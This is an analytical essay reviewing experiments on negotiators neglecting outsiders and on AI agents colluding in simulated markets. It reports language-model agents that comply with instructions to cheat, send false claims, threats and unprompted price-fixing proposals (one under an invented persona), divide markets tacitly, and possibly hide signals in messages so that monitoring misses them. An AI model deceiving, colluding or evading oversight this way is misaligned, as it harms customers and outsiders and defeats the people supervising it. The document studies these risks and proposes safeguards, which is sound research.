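The drug company Merck sold two effective but slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation. Merck kept making the drugs for Ovation under contract, and Ovation raised their prices at least tenfold. Merck could have raised the prices itself, but the Program on Negotiation thinks the sale appealed to both companies because it was profitable and spared Merck the bad publicity. The patients took no part in the negotiation, and public criticism was one of the few things that might have protected them. If the Program is right, the sale was attractive partly because it weakened that protection.

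Bazerman, Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam and Joshua Greene turned the case into an experiment. Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read about a company that sold the drug to a smaller firm, which then raised the price to $15. People who read only one version were more forgiving of the sale than of the direct increase, although the sale left patients paying more. Another group, however, read both versions side by side and saw the indirect increase as an ethical problem.

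### When helping outsiders costs nothing

Negotiators may neglect outsiders because they don't notice them, don't care about them, or care too little to give anything up for them. The four experiments in *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with 458 students in Germany, removed the third reason by letting each pair of negotiators help outsiders without reducing the pair's combined points.

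The participants played managers of trading posts who had to agree on the delivery of eight goods. Each good had five options, and every option also gave points to trading posts that took no part in the negotiation. In the first experiment, an online scenario, people made offers to an imaginary counterpart. In the other three, pairs bargained face to face.

In the second experiment, the negotiators wanted opposite things on stone and iron and cared equally about both goods, so they could only divide a fixed 560 points. But each outsider affected by these goods cared about one more than the other.

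| Deal on stone and iron | First negotiator | Second negotiator | First outsider | Second outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both | 280 | 280 | 400 | 400 |
| First negotiator gets its way on iron, second on stone | 280 | 280 | 480 | 480 |
| First negotiator gets its way on stone, second on iron | 280 | 280 | 320 | 320 |

The middle row shows logrolling on behalf of the outsiders. The positions were reversed on wood and amber, so the negotiators could gain 80 points each by trading without changing the outsiders' total. The other four goods repeated these two patterns.

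The study's design made the outsiders easy to notice. Both negotiators could see the outsiders' points, but had to learn each other's priorities by talking. The researchers also told them they might be invited back in six months to negotiate with the same outsiders, who would know what the first deal had been.

The 31 pairs still did better for themselves than for the outsiders. Each group's total could range from 2,400 to 3,040 points. The pairs averaged 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the outsiders, which are 68% and 53% of the way from the lowest possible total to the highest. The difference was 0.94 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Zhang and colleagues call it the proximity effect.

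They also call the neglect irrational. This is debatable, because a negotiator who wants only points has no reason to prefer any row of the table. Meeting halfway on every good would have brought both groups to 50%, so the outsiders got about what they could expect from indifferent negotiators. The pairs mostly failed to help the outsiders but left them no worse off than a plain compromise would have.

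The online scenario gave weaker evidence. Its 76 participants knew everyone's points. Their offers averaged 3,441 points for all three parties combined when the extra value lay in trades with the counterpart, and 3,325 when it lay in trades that suited the outsider. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Outsiders who lose when the negotiators gain

In the third experiment, with 105 pairs, the researchers varied whether outsiders gained (positive interdependence) or lost (negative interdependence) when the negotiators they depended on gained. Some pairs could create extra value only through trades that suited themselves, and others only through trades that suited the outsiders.

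The table shows the average combined total for negotiators and outsiders, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible result and 100% is the highest.

| | Extra value available to negotiators | Extra value available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Positive interdependence | 80% | 75% |
| Negative interdependence | 76% | 54% |

The proximity effect was substantial with negative interdependence, accounting for 18% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.18). It was smaller and not statistically significant when interdependence was positive.

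People's offers during the talks followed the same pattern. The researchers scored logrolling from −16 to +16, where +16 means that someone always gave way on the less important goods in return for the more important ones. With negative interdependence, pairs scored 6.66 when the trades would help themselves and 0.41 when the trades would help outsiders. With positive interdependence, the scores were 7.46 and 7.05.

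Zhang and colleagues infer that the students could find trades that helped outsiders but lacked the motivation when their own interests and the outsiders' were opposed. That is plausible, though the two tasks may not have been equally easy. If an outsider gains when the negotiator gains, the negotiator can help by pushing harder for the goods that matter most to the outsider. If their interests are opposed, the negotiator has to give way on those goods, which feels like losing even if the negotiator gets the points back elsewhere.

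The split creates the same conflict of interest between the hauliers' customers and the firms, so these customers are the kind of outsiders negotiators seem most likely to neglect.

The fourth experiment tested a short writing exercise on 55 pairs, all under negative interdependence. Before the talks, about half the pairs answered four questions about their future dealings with the outsiders, such as how the outsiders' decisions could affect their own trading post. The other pairs answered questions about the goods.

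| Average points | With the exercise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | 2,091 | 2,079 |
| Outsiders | 1,921 | 1,814 |

The outsiders gained 107 points, a medium to large effect (partial η² = 0.14), and the negotiators gave up nothing. The exercise closed a little over a third of the gap between the two groups. But its questions appealed to self-interest as much as to conscience, because they asked people to imagine they might need the outsiders one day. A firm has more reason to worry about a supplier it has shut out of a deal, which it may well need later, than about a thousand scattered customers.

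When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the gap was about a tenth of the extra value on offer (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 16%). Outsiders in these experiments received more or fewer points but never suffered a loss. Real harm could change the result in either direction. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that people bargain more selfishly over burdens than over benefits, but many people also think that causing harm is worse than withholding help.

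### When somebody has to pay

Sparing their customers would cost the hauliers money. Experiments in which any money the outsider gets reduces what the negotiators keep are closer to that case.

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and another, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, nobody gets anything. In 1998 Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a third player, who received a share but had no say. The proposer divided 120 points and had to give everyone at least 5. Proposers typically offered the responder a substantial share and left the third player with little more than the minimum. Responders showed hardly any sign of refusing offers for the third player's sake.

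People are often more generous to a powerless stranger when they have nobody else to satisfy. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give another, who can't refuse. A 2011 review by Christoph Engel put the average gift at about 28% of the total. This suggests that the third player did badly partly because the proposer was trying to satisfy someone who could refuse, though the comparison is rough because the experiments differed in many ways.

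John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe studied the responders more closely in 2001. A proposer divided $15 among three people, and one of the other two, picked at random, accepted or refused for everyone. After a refusal, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third player could receive a consolation prize, which the researchers varied up to $12. Responders refused low offers about as often whatever the size of this prize, though it should have affected their decisions if they cared how they stood relative to everyone in the game. They seem to have reacted to how the proposer treated them and largely disregarded the third player.

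In Armin Falk and Nora Szech's experiment in *Morals and Markets* (2013), the outsider was a mouse. Participants who decided alone could take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. About 46% took the money. In a market, a seller and a buyer could divide €20 if they agreed to the mouse's death. About 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less when they faced a single buyer, and about 76% were in a market with several buyers and sellers. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, so the experiment saved some of them. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction erodes moral values.

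Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later replicated the difference but disputed the explanation. The traders had several rounds in which to reach a deal, while the people who decided alone had chosen only once. After running further versions of the experiment, they attributed the erosion to repetition rather than the market. For example, someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann had warned in 2015 against drawing policy conclusions from the original result.

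If repetition is the cause, it could matter a lot for software, because a program that negotiates thousands of contracts has far more opportunities to accept a harmful term than a manager who signs ten a year.

### What changes when somebody else does the bargaining

In a 2010 experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, some people decided for themselves how much money to share with a stranger, while others hired an agent to decide. The agents competed to be hired. Strangers received much less when agents made the decision. The people who hired agents didn't have to ask anyone to be selfish, because they could switch to an agent who kept more for them. They also felt less responsible for the outcome.

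The market for negotiating software could work the same way. A firm that always buys the program with the best record also selects for any harm to outsiders that helped the program achieve it. As in the Merck case, people may judge the firm more leniently because it did not take the harmful step itself.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were when they had to give a program explicit rules for reporting them. When they only set the program a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%. A vague goal let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. "Get me the best deal" is a similar instruction, because a haulier can give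 it to an agent without ever mentioning splitting the region.

In the same study, human agents often refused direct instructions to cheat, while language-model agents usually complied. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the others tested, and they may behave differently. The experiments also tested false reporting rather than bargaining, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would treat an outsider to a deal.

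### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied delegation in actual bargaining. Working in groups of three, 243 people played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI assistance, and chose at every turn whether to use it.

- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
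- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, the researchers used 72 groups that had played without AI in Qian and colleagues' earlier study.

| Assistance available | Share of the best possible joint surplus | Players who would choose it again |
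|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

People liked the adviser best, but groups earned most when they had access to the delegate. The evidence that they earned more with this access than without AI is only suggestive (p = 0.10 after correcting for the three comparisons).

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the three kinds of assistance to how people handled the model's proposals. Players changed 29% of the offers that the adviser recommended, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. When people made their own choices, they again favoured even swaps, while the delegate's larger trades went straight to the other players. The researchers point out that even swaps may be worth more outside the laboratory than they seem, because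 they help people who will meet again to trust each other. Favouring even swaps for this reason shows consideration for the trading partner but does little for anyone outside the trade.

The players who did not use the delegate apparently gained the most from it. Each figure below is one player's average gain as a share of the best possible joint surplus for the group.

| Player | Average gain |
|---|---|
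| In a group without AI | 17.9% |
| Used the delegate for at least one proposal | 20.1% |
| Had access to the delegate but never used it for a proposal | 21.8% |
| Had access to the adviser but never used it for a proposal | 16.2% |

One explanation is that the delegate proposed better trades and the other players profited by accepting them. If so, the delegate benefited people who had not asked for an agent, which would count against the fear that AI agents mainly exploit those without one. Even trades that people proposed by hand created 13% to 16% more joint surplus in the delegate games than in the other games.

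The evidence for this spillover is weak, however. The non-users' gain was not significant after correction (p = 0.16). Players chose whether to use the delegate, so the better bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. If good AI proposals had caused the gain, non-users in the adviser games should have benefited too, because players there accepted almost the same number of AI-assisted offers (158 against 160), but those non-users earned slightly less than players in groups without any AI. Players also did not do significantly better when the other two used AI more often for their proposals. Finally, players didn't know when the others were using AI, and might have been more suspicious of its offers if they had.

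A player who doesn't use the AI can still propose trades and refuse bad ones, so they are not an outsider like the hauliers' customers. The closest to an outsider in this game is the third player in each trade, who neither made the offer nor got the deal. The trade doesn't change this player's chips, but it can affect what they can buy. If one player buys all of another's blue chips, the third player can no longer buy any from that seller. The trade might also help the third player, for instance by giving the seller green chips to spend on a later trade with them. The comparison between users and non-users doesn't isolate this effect, so it doesn't show whether a trade helps or harms the third player.

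### Would a language-model agent spare an absent person?

The prompt in *Choose Your Agent* gave the delegate the "sole directive" of obtaining the largest possible surplus for its player. An agent with that instruction needs to consider other people only to predict what they will accept. Liu and colleagues, Liang and Xu, and Vaccaro and colleagues likewise measured how well language models bargained by the negotiating parties' gains. Those results don't show whether a model would give up anything for someone absent from the negotiation, but the other experiments allow some guesses.

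Information about outsiders is probably not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues' students could see the outsiders' points and still did little for those whose interests opposed their own. Language models showed a similar weakness in Sarker and colleagues' five-party talks, where scores for how far to trust the other parties did not reliably help until the prompt explained how to use them. An agent that receives a table of the customers' losses might therefore ignore it unless the principal says how much those losses should count.

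Models could be better or worse than people at considering outsiders. They learn from human writing and may have picked up the human habit of focusing on whoever can reject a deal. But their developers also train them to avoid causing harm, so a model might object unprompted to a deal that would make a cancer drug ten times more expensive.

It would be harder for a model to object if the harm came from one clause among ten and nobody had described it as harmful. The instructions for haulier A's agent may list only what each option is worth to haulier A. The agent would then have to infer that splitting the areas harms customers.

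## Do AI agents collude when they can negotiate with each other?

Language-model agents in several simulated markets have proposed price-fixing to their competitors, although nobody told them to. Agents could write to one another in some simulations, while in others they could only decide how much of each product to make or watch one another's prices. The simulations with messages are closest to a negotiation, but the clearest measurement of what customers lose comes from one without messages.

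### Vending businesses that can email their competitors

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the company Andon Labs. It usually has four language-model agents, each running a vending-machine business at the same spot in San Francisco and competing for the same customers. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees and goes out of business after ten days in a row without paying. It buys stock from suppliers, sets its own retail prices and can see its competitors' prices and stock. It can also send a competitor money, goods or a private email. Its score is its own profit over one simulated year.

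The instructions told the agents to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion. Over 20 simulated years, agents running on 13 models sent one another 2,583 emails.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, sorted the emails using a codebook, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a collusive proposal, whether or not anyone acted on it. By this definition, 325 emails were misaligned, and every simulated year had some.

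| Type of email | Share of misaligned emails | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | 65% | 8.2% |
| Collusion, explicit or tacit | about 21% | about 2.6% |
| Manipulation or threat | about 14% | about 1.8% |
| All misaligned emails | 100% | 12.6% |

The collusive emails averaged three or four per simulated year. Their share of all emails is a poor measure of how much of the market a cartel covered, because most emails were routine updates, questions and thanks, and a single accepted proposal could set prices for months.

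### Buying together and selling together

The codebook's main test for collusion is whether the agents are trying to coordinate what they sell, rather than what they buy. An email that suggests a common retail price, a division of customers or products, or a limit on sales is collusive, while one that suggests a joint order from a supplier is neutral. An agent that raises or matches a price on its own initiative counts as competing.

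Li and colleagues treat joint purchasing as neutral because the suppliers in the simulation serve thousands of customers, so four vending machines can't dictate terms to them. That is reasonable here, but if four firms bought most of a small farm's harvest, an agreement on what to pay would harm the farmer in the same way that an agreement on retail prices harms customers.

Some emails contain both kinds of proposal, and the codebook counts these as collusive. In its example, an email proposes pooling an order to get cans for $1.45 each and selling them for $3.00 each, with no undercutting. This is a small multi-issue package. An agent that would rather undercut its competitor might still accept the price floor to get the cheaper cans.

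Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a similar offer to a business run by Gemini 3 Pro. Writing as "Charlie Downs", it claimed that it and two other operators had been talking about coordinating prices to keep everyone's margins healthy. It proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. In its reasoning before the email, the agent treated price coordination as routine business, alongside placing an order. In the United States, such an email between real firms could be an unlawful invitation to collude, even if the recipient refused.

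The agents' reasoning suggests that collusive proposals were more deliberate than false claims. Li and colleagues had reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, 131 of which contained false claims. They found no explicit plan to deceive in the reasoning for those 131, but for 33 of the other 87 they found an explicit plan to do what the email did, mostly to collude. More of the emails may have been planned, because the researchers could read only a summary of each agent's reasoning. Many of the false claims were about past payments that the agent could have looked up in its bank records.

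Agents rarely objected to collusion in writing. About 87% of emails were coded as neutral and 12.6% as misaligned, so less than 1% can have been in the codebook's separate category for emails that reject a proposal because it is anticompetitive. More proposals than that may have failed, because an agent could also ignore a proposal or decline it without giving a reason.

The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also sorted the emails, had the highest share. Some models sent as few as 21 emails, so a ranking would be unreliable. Most misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were explicit proposals to collude, while most from other models were false claims. Models that earned more when they ran a vending business alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

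### Shortages and replies in kind

An agent's odds of sending a competitor a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from that competitor had been misaligned, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. The association also held when the researchers compared each agent with its own average, so it isn't only that worse-behaved agents tend to email each other. They did not analyse collusion separately here. A collusive reply to a collusive email may simply be an acceptance, since the codebook counts accepting a price-fixing proposal as well as making one.

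Agents that were short of stock also sent more misaligned emails, with odds 1.58 times as high. But when Li and colleagues separated the emails by type, they found that the increase came from manipulation. For collusion and threats together, the estimated odds were 0.86 times as high, and the data were compatible with anything from 0.31 to 2.35 times. So the study offers no evidence that shortages lead agents to fix prices, and an agent with little stock would gain little from a higher price.

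Misaligned emails became rarer as the year went on, with the odds falling by about 10% every 30 days. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite. One possible explanation they give is that agents test their competitors early and then settle into a routine. If that routine were a cartel, fewer misaligned emails would not necessarily mean less collusion, because competitors that have already agreed on a price need few further emails about it.

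### How good was the classifier?

To check the model's sorting, one researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, using a codebook the same person had written. The model agreed on 92% of them, but this overstates how well it detects misaligned emails, because most of the 50 were harmless. The reported error rates imply that it found four of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. Three missed emails are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the true rate may be higher than 12.6%.

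Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with two other models as judges, which gave rates of 11.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 10.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra). But all three judges gave the 50 test emails the same broad labels, including the wrong ones, so they could all be misjudging the rate in the same way. Even when the researchers excluded every email classed as a false claim, misaligned emails appeared in 17 of the 20 simulated years.

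The study measured messages, not harm to customers. It also checked whether agents kept their promises to send a competitor money or goods. Agents kept 57% of the 58 promises made in misaligned emails and 32% of the 467 made in neutral ones. Agents may therefore be capable of carrying out a dubious deal, but keeping a promise to send goods is different from keeping to an agreed price.

The agents' profits don't show whether they colluded either. The models earned $1,447 on average in the Arena and $3,076 when they ran a vending business alone. The lower profits in the Arena could be due to competition, or to sharing customers, which even the members of a perfect cartel would have to do.

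### Sellers with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies a simulated bidding market with an optional chat channel. Each agent was given the goal of maximising its total profit over the trading session and was described in the prompt as a pure execution algorithm. According to the post, models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set price floors. In one message, a seller suggested that all sellers ask for 63, the highest bid in the market, and that nobody undercut that price.

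The prompt may have contributed to this. An agent told it is only an execution algorithm with a profit target has less reason to consider the law than one acting for a named company. The evidence consists of messages and market outcomes. In such a market, whatever the sellers gain from a higher price on a trade comes directly from the buyer.

In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues compared simulated auctions with and without messages between sellers. The sellers coordinated more when they could message each other, and some models were more likely to coordinate than others. Without messages, a seller trying to raise prices has to post a high price first, and it may lose sales until the others follow, if they do.

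Agents can sometimes coordinate in public instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to 冷眸's summary for Chinese readers, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), agents could reach collusive prices through public signals without communicating directly. Agents running on the same underlying model also tended to make the same important decisions. If both hauliers rent the same model, each agent may be able to predict the other's response well enough to coordinate without sending a message.

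Anthropic presents these results as examples meant to start a discussion, so they don't show how often real agents would collude. The pricing result is about sellers' prices and signals. These are more closely tied to customer harm than emails are, but they don't by themselves measure how much customers lost.

### Agents that divide the products between them

The hauliers' split has a close counterpart in experiments on Cournot competition. In this kind of competition, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises.

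Suppose two firms can both make products X and Y. Each unit costs 2, and the price of each product is 14 minus the total number of units of that product. If both firms make both products, each does best with 4 units of X and 4 of Y. If they divide the products, each makes 6 units of its own product.

| | Both firms make both products | Each firm makes one product |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 8 | 6 |
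| Price | 6 | 8 |
| Profit of each firm | 32 | 36 |
| Customers' gain from both products | 64 | 36 |

The two firms gain 8 points from the division, and their customers lose 28. Either firm could earn 9 points more in a single round by also making 3 units of the other's product, so the division lasts only if both expect to lose from a return to competition.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues gave this kind of problem to language-model agents that remembered earlier rounds. The agents came to specialise in different products, although they were not told to collude and could not write to each other.

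Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with six pairings of newer agents, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models. Without safeguards, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. A ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. A public system of rules and penalties, described in the next section, reduced the rate to 5.6%.

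The researchers mainly measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product became. They counted only specialisation and concentration above a benchmark, because specialisation is not always harmful. If one firm makes X more cheaply and the other makes Y more cheaply, some division of the products between them saves money and may even lower prices. The main result describes the structure of the market and does not include customers' losses, although these can be calculated from the quantities in a model with known demand.

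This experiment resembles the hauliers' situation more than most experiments do, because the agents divide a market instead of fixing one price. But they reach the division over many rounds, by making moves and watching the responses, whereas negotiating agents could propose it in one sentence.

### Agents that only watch prices

The oldest results come from programs that can't write. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn the most profitable price by trial and error, compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents could also sustain high prices, and that the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices were.

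Both studies used similar or identical sellers. Real competitors may use different software, have different data and be more or less patient for profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such differences matter. Its agents ran on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each round, an agent set a price without knowing how demand worked, then learned its own sales and profit. The researchers varied an agent's patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

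| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
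| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When the agents differed in either patience or data, prices rose less than half as much. Both results fit the conditions for a stable cartel, whose members have to be patient and able to notice cheating. A Q-learning program and a language model never settled into lasting collusion, because the Q-learning program doesn't recognise the pricing patterns the language model uses to try to establish cooperation.

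A difference in size between the models did not help customers. The larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to reach it than two models of equal size. Policymakers who count on variety among AI products would therefore have to consider what kind of variety there is.

The figure for three sellers is odd, since more competitors normally make collusion harder. Part of the increase may come from measuring prices against the competitive price, which usually falls when a seller joins the market. The same high price is then further above it. But the three agents took longer to agree than two, and five did not sustain high prices within the experiment.

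Keppo and colleagues measured prices and treated the increase as the harm, without calculating what customers lost. They repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini and found that the main results held. Those agents also responded when explicitly told not to collude, whereas the written ban had no reliable effect on the agents in the quantity experiment. The two studies used different models, markets and wordings, so their conflicting results are hard to reconcile.

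Some evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins there only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Those algorithms were not language models and did not negotiate.

### The same model with high and low prices

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, directly measured how much of the surplus customers keep. In their main market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. High prices are hard to sustain because a tiny price cut wins the whole market. The total surplus is fixed, so the price only determines how sellers and customers divide it.

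The researchers used language-model agents in two main ways. In one, the agent chose a new price every round after reading the full history of its own and its rival's prices. In the other, the agent received a summary of its own results without the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it set the probability of charging each price, and a program then used those probabilities to draw its prices for the following rounds.

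| Sellers | Customers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Two agents with full price histories | 15% |
| Two agents with summaries | 95% |
| One agent with summaries and one standard learning program | 72–84% |

To find out which part of the set-up made the difference, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market, where customers have preferences between the sellers' products. Letting the agent assign probabilities to prices instead of choosing a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history reduced the price rise by roughly half, and all the changes together removed 87% of the possible rise. Each version had only five runs, and individual runs varied widely.

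Hiding a rival's prices from an agent does not reliably keep prices low. In one run, an agent with a full history competed with an agent that had only summaries and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. Late in the run, prices averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive price of at most about 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. When both agents could see prices, they settled close to the ceiling, and one regularly charged slightly less than the other and took most of the profit.

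Two sellers can reach a high price even when one of them only follows a simple rule. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the language model charged the same price as the rule. Both then made a sale in every round, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the price ceiling.

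The study also makes it less certain that having more sellers protects customers. Three agents with full price histories ended at an average of 0.26, after several failed attempts to keep prices up. Four agents reached the ceiling after 74 rounds and stayed there. These were single runs and used a different model from Keppo and colleagues' five-seller test, so they don't refute it, but they do show that four sellers are not always enough to protect customers.

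Language models can also help customers. Against standard learning programs, the agents with summaries earned over 70% of the sellers' profit by undercutting their rivals. A firm may buy such an agent to compete harder, and prices may rise only later, when its rivals buy one too. Because "collusion" has a legal meaning, Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for high prices that arise without an agreement.

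### When a team runs several copies of one agent

In the collusion track of ANAC's supply-chain league, which the first section introduced, teams deliberately build their agents to coordinate. For instance, one copy of a team's agent could buy up a material at a loss so that another copy can sell it at a high price.

The league ranks entrants by their agents' profit, but the rankings don't show how much of that profit came from coordination. A team whose agent trades well alone will also do well with several copies of it. Comparing the six agents that entered both tracks in 2019 wouldn't isolate the effect of coordination, because their opponents also differed between the tracks. The league did not set out to measure harm to the final customers.

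Copies that serve one team resemble branches of a single company more than competing firms. They have no conflict over how to divide the gains and no reason to cheat one another. The hauliers' agents would still have that conflict and a reason to cheat if they ran on the same model, because each would work for a different haulier. The track can show what well-coordinated agents can do in a supply chain, but not whether rivals' agents would start to coordinate on their own.

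### Tacit collusion between a platform and its sellers

All the collusion described so far is between competitors. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", which is between parties at different stages of supply. An online platform and its sellers learn complementary strategies that exploit biases in customers' AI shopping agents, at the customers' expense. The platform and sellers don't have to make an agreement to do this.

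Suppose a shopping agent always picks the first product on the page unless it costs over 10% more than the cheapest equivalent. The seller in first place discovers that it can charge £22 for something that costs £20 elsewhere. The platform, which takes a 10% commission, discovers that it earns £2.20 instead of £2 when it lists this seller first. The seller and the platform have each responded only to their own results, but the seller now keeps £19.80 instead of £18, the platform gains 20p, and the shopper loses £2.

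Unlike the hauliers' customers, the shopper has a delegated agent that can refuse. But that is of little use if the agent has a predictable weakness and nobody has told the shopper about it. More sellers wouldn't necessarily help either, because they would compete for first place on the page. Affonso's result concerns harm to consumers and not merely messages, but the higher prices it describes come from biased purchasing, so it is little evidence of whether two negotiating firms would agree on a harmful clause.

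### From emails and prices to whole packages

None of these experiments had two rivals' agents negotiate a lawful contract and recorded whether they added a clause that harms customers. The vending business experiments came closest, since agents could combine joint orders, sales of stock and retail prices in one deal. They show that current models will make such offers in writing. The price experiments show that agents can keep prices high for long periods, and that customers can then lose most of the surplus.

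Negotiation could remove some of the obstacles that Keppo and colleagues found. For example, each haulier from the section on collusion earns 7 points a year with the split, 4 without it and 12 in a year when it cheats. The split lasts only if both firms value a point next year at 0.625 points or more today. If B valued it at only 0.5, B would cheat.

If A pays B 1 point at the end of every year in which B has kept to its own area, B's yearly profit rises to 8, and its threshold falls to

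(12 − 8)/(12 − 4) = 0.5,

which is just low enough. A's yearly profit falls to 6 and its threshold rises to 0.75, which a patient firm can still meet. Agents that can only post prices have no direct way to make this payment. Agents that negotiate over a depot can write it into the contract as a share of the yard's upkeep.

Negotiation may also reduce differences in data between firms. A depot contract could, for legitimate reasons, require each firm to report how many lorries it will send and when, and these reports would also help each firm detect cheating. If seeing a rival's prices makes high prices easier to sustain, such reports might also make a division of the areas easier to sustain.

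Other features of real deals make collusion less likely. Managers often have to approve a contract, and in some countries they can go to prison for joining a cartel, whereas the only penalty in the simulations was a lower profit. Firms may renew a contract once a year, which gives their agents far fewer rounds to learn from than the 300 or 2,000 in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. A company can also instruct its agent to obey competition law, although the evidence on whether this works is mixed. The experiments mostly compare agents with each other or with theory, so they don't show whether managers in the same position would collude less.

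When agents negotiate in words, transcripts are better evidence than prices because they can show a proposal to collude that a price record would not. But agents can hide signals in innocent-looking messages, so a transcript without such a proposal does not prove that they competed.

The hauliers' split of the region would be easier to maintain than the price agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed. The vending businesses would have had to check one another's prices for every product and respond each time a supplier's cost changed. Haulier B would only have to notice A's lorries in B's half of the region.

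## How can outsiders be protected?

The hauliers' agents split the areas because neither agent's utility function includes the customers' loss of 12 points. One remedy is to have each agent's function subtract a fixed fraction of any harm to outsiders from what a package brings its principal. That fraction is the weight the agent gives to outsiders.

### How much weight is enough?

The split gives each firm 3 points, so an agent with weight w values it at 3 − 12w. The table assumes that the agents can also pay each other.

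| A's weight | B's weight | Value of the split to A's agent | Value to B's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Split |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | +3 | B pays A 1 point, and they split |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Both serve everyone |
| 0.6 | 0 | −4.2 | +3 | Both serve everyone |

In the second row, A's agent accepts the split in return for 1 point, and B is still 2 points better off. In general, the agents agree on the split if their weights add up to less than one half, because then 6 − 12 × (sum of the weights) is above zero. One agent with a weight above one half is therefore enough to keep both firms serving everyone, even if the other agent counts only its own firm's gain.

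The weights can also be too high. Suppose another term gives each firm 5 points and takes 8 from customers, so total surplus rises by 2. Two agents with a weight of 1 would each calculate 5 − 8 = −3 and refuse, because both count the whole loss. With a weight of one half each, they would accept that term (5 − 4 = 1) and refuse the split (3 − 6 = −3). Weights that add up to 1 make the two agents maximise total surplus, but customers would still lose 8 points from the term the agents accept.

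The agents also have to know how large the harm is. If their weights add up to 1 but they estimate the customers' loss at 5 instead of 12, they split the areas, and neither firm has a reason to correct the estimate.

### Who chooses the weight?

If the hauliers choose the weight themselves, they will probably choose zero. Suppose both agents have a weight of 0.3, so both hauliers serve everyone and each gets 12 points. If A switches to an agent with a weight of zero, that agent can give B's agent 1 point in return for accepting the split, and A ends up with 14. B has the same incentive to switch.

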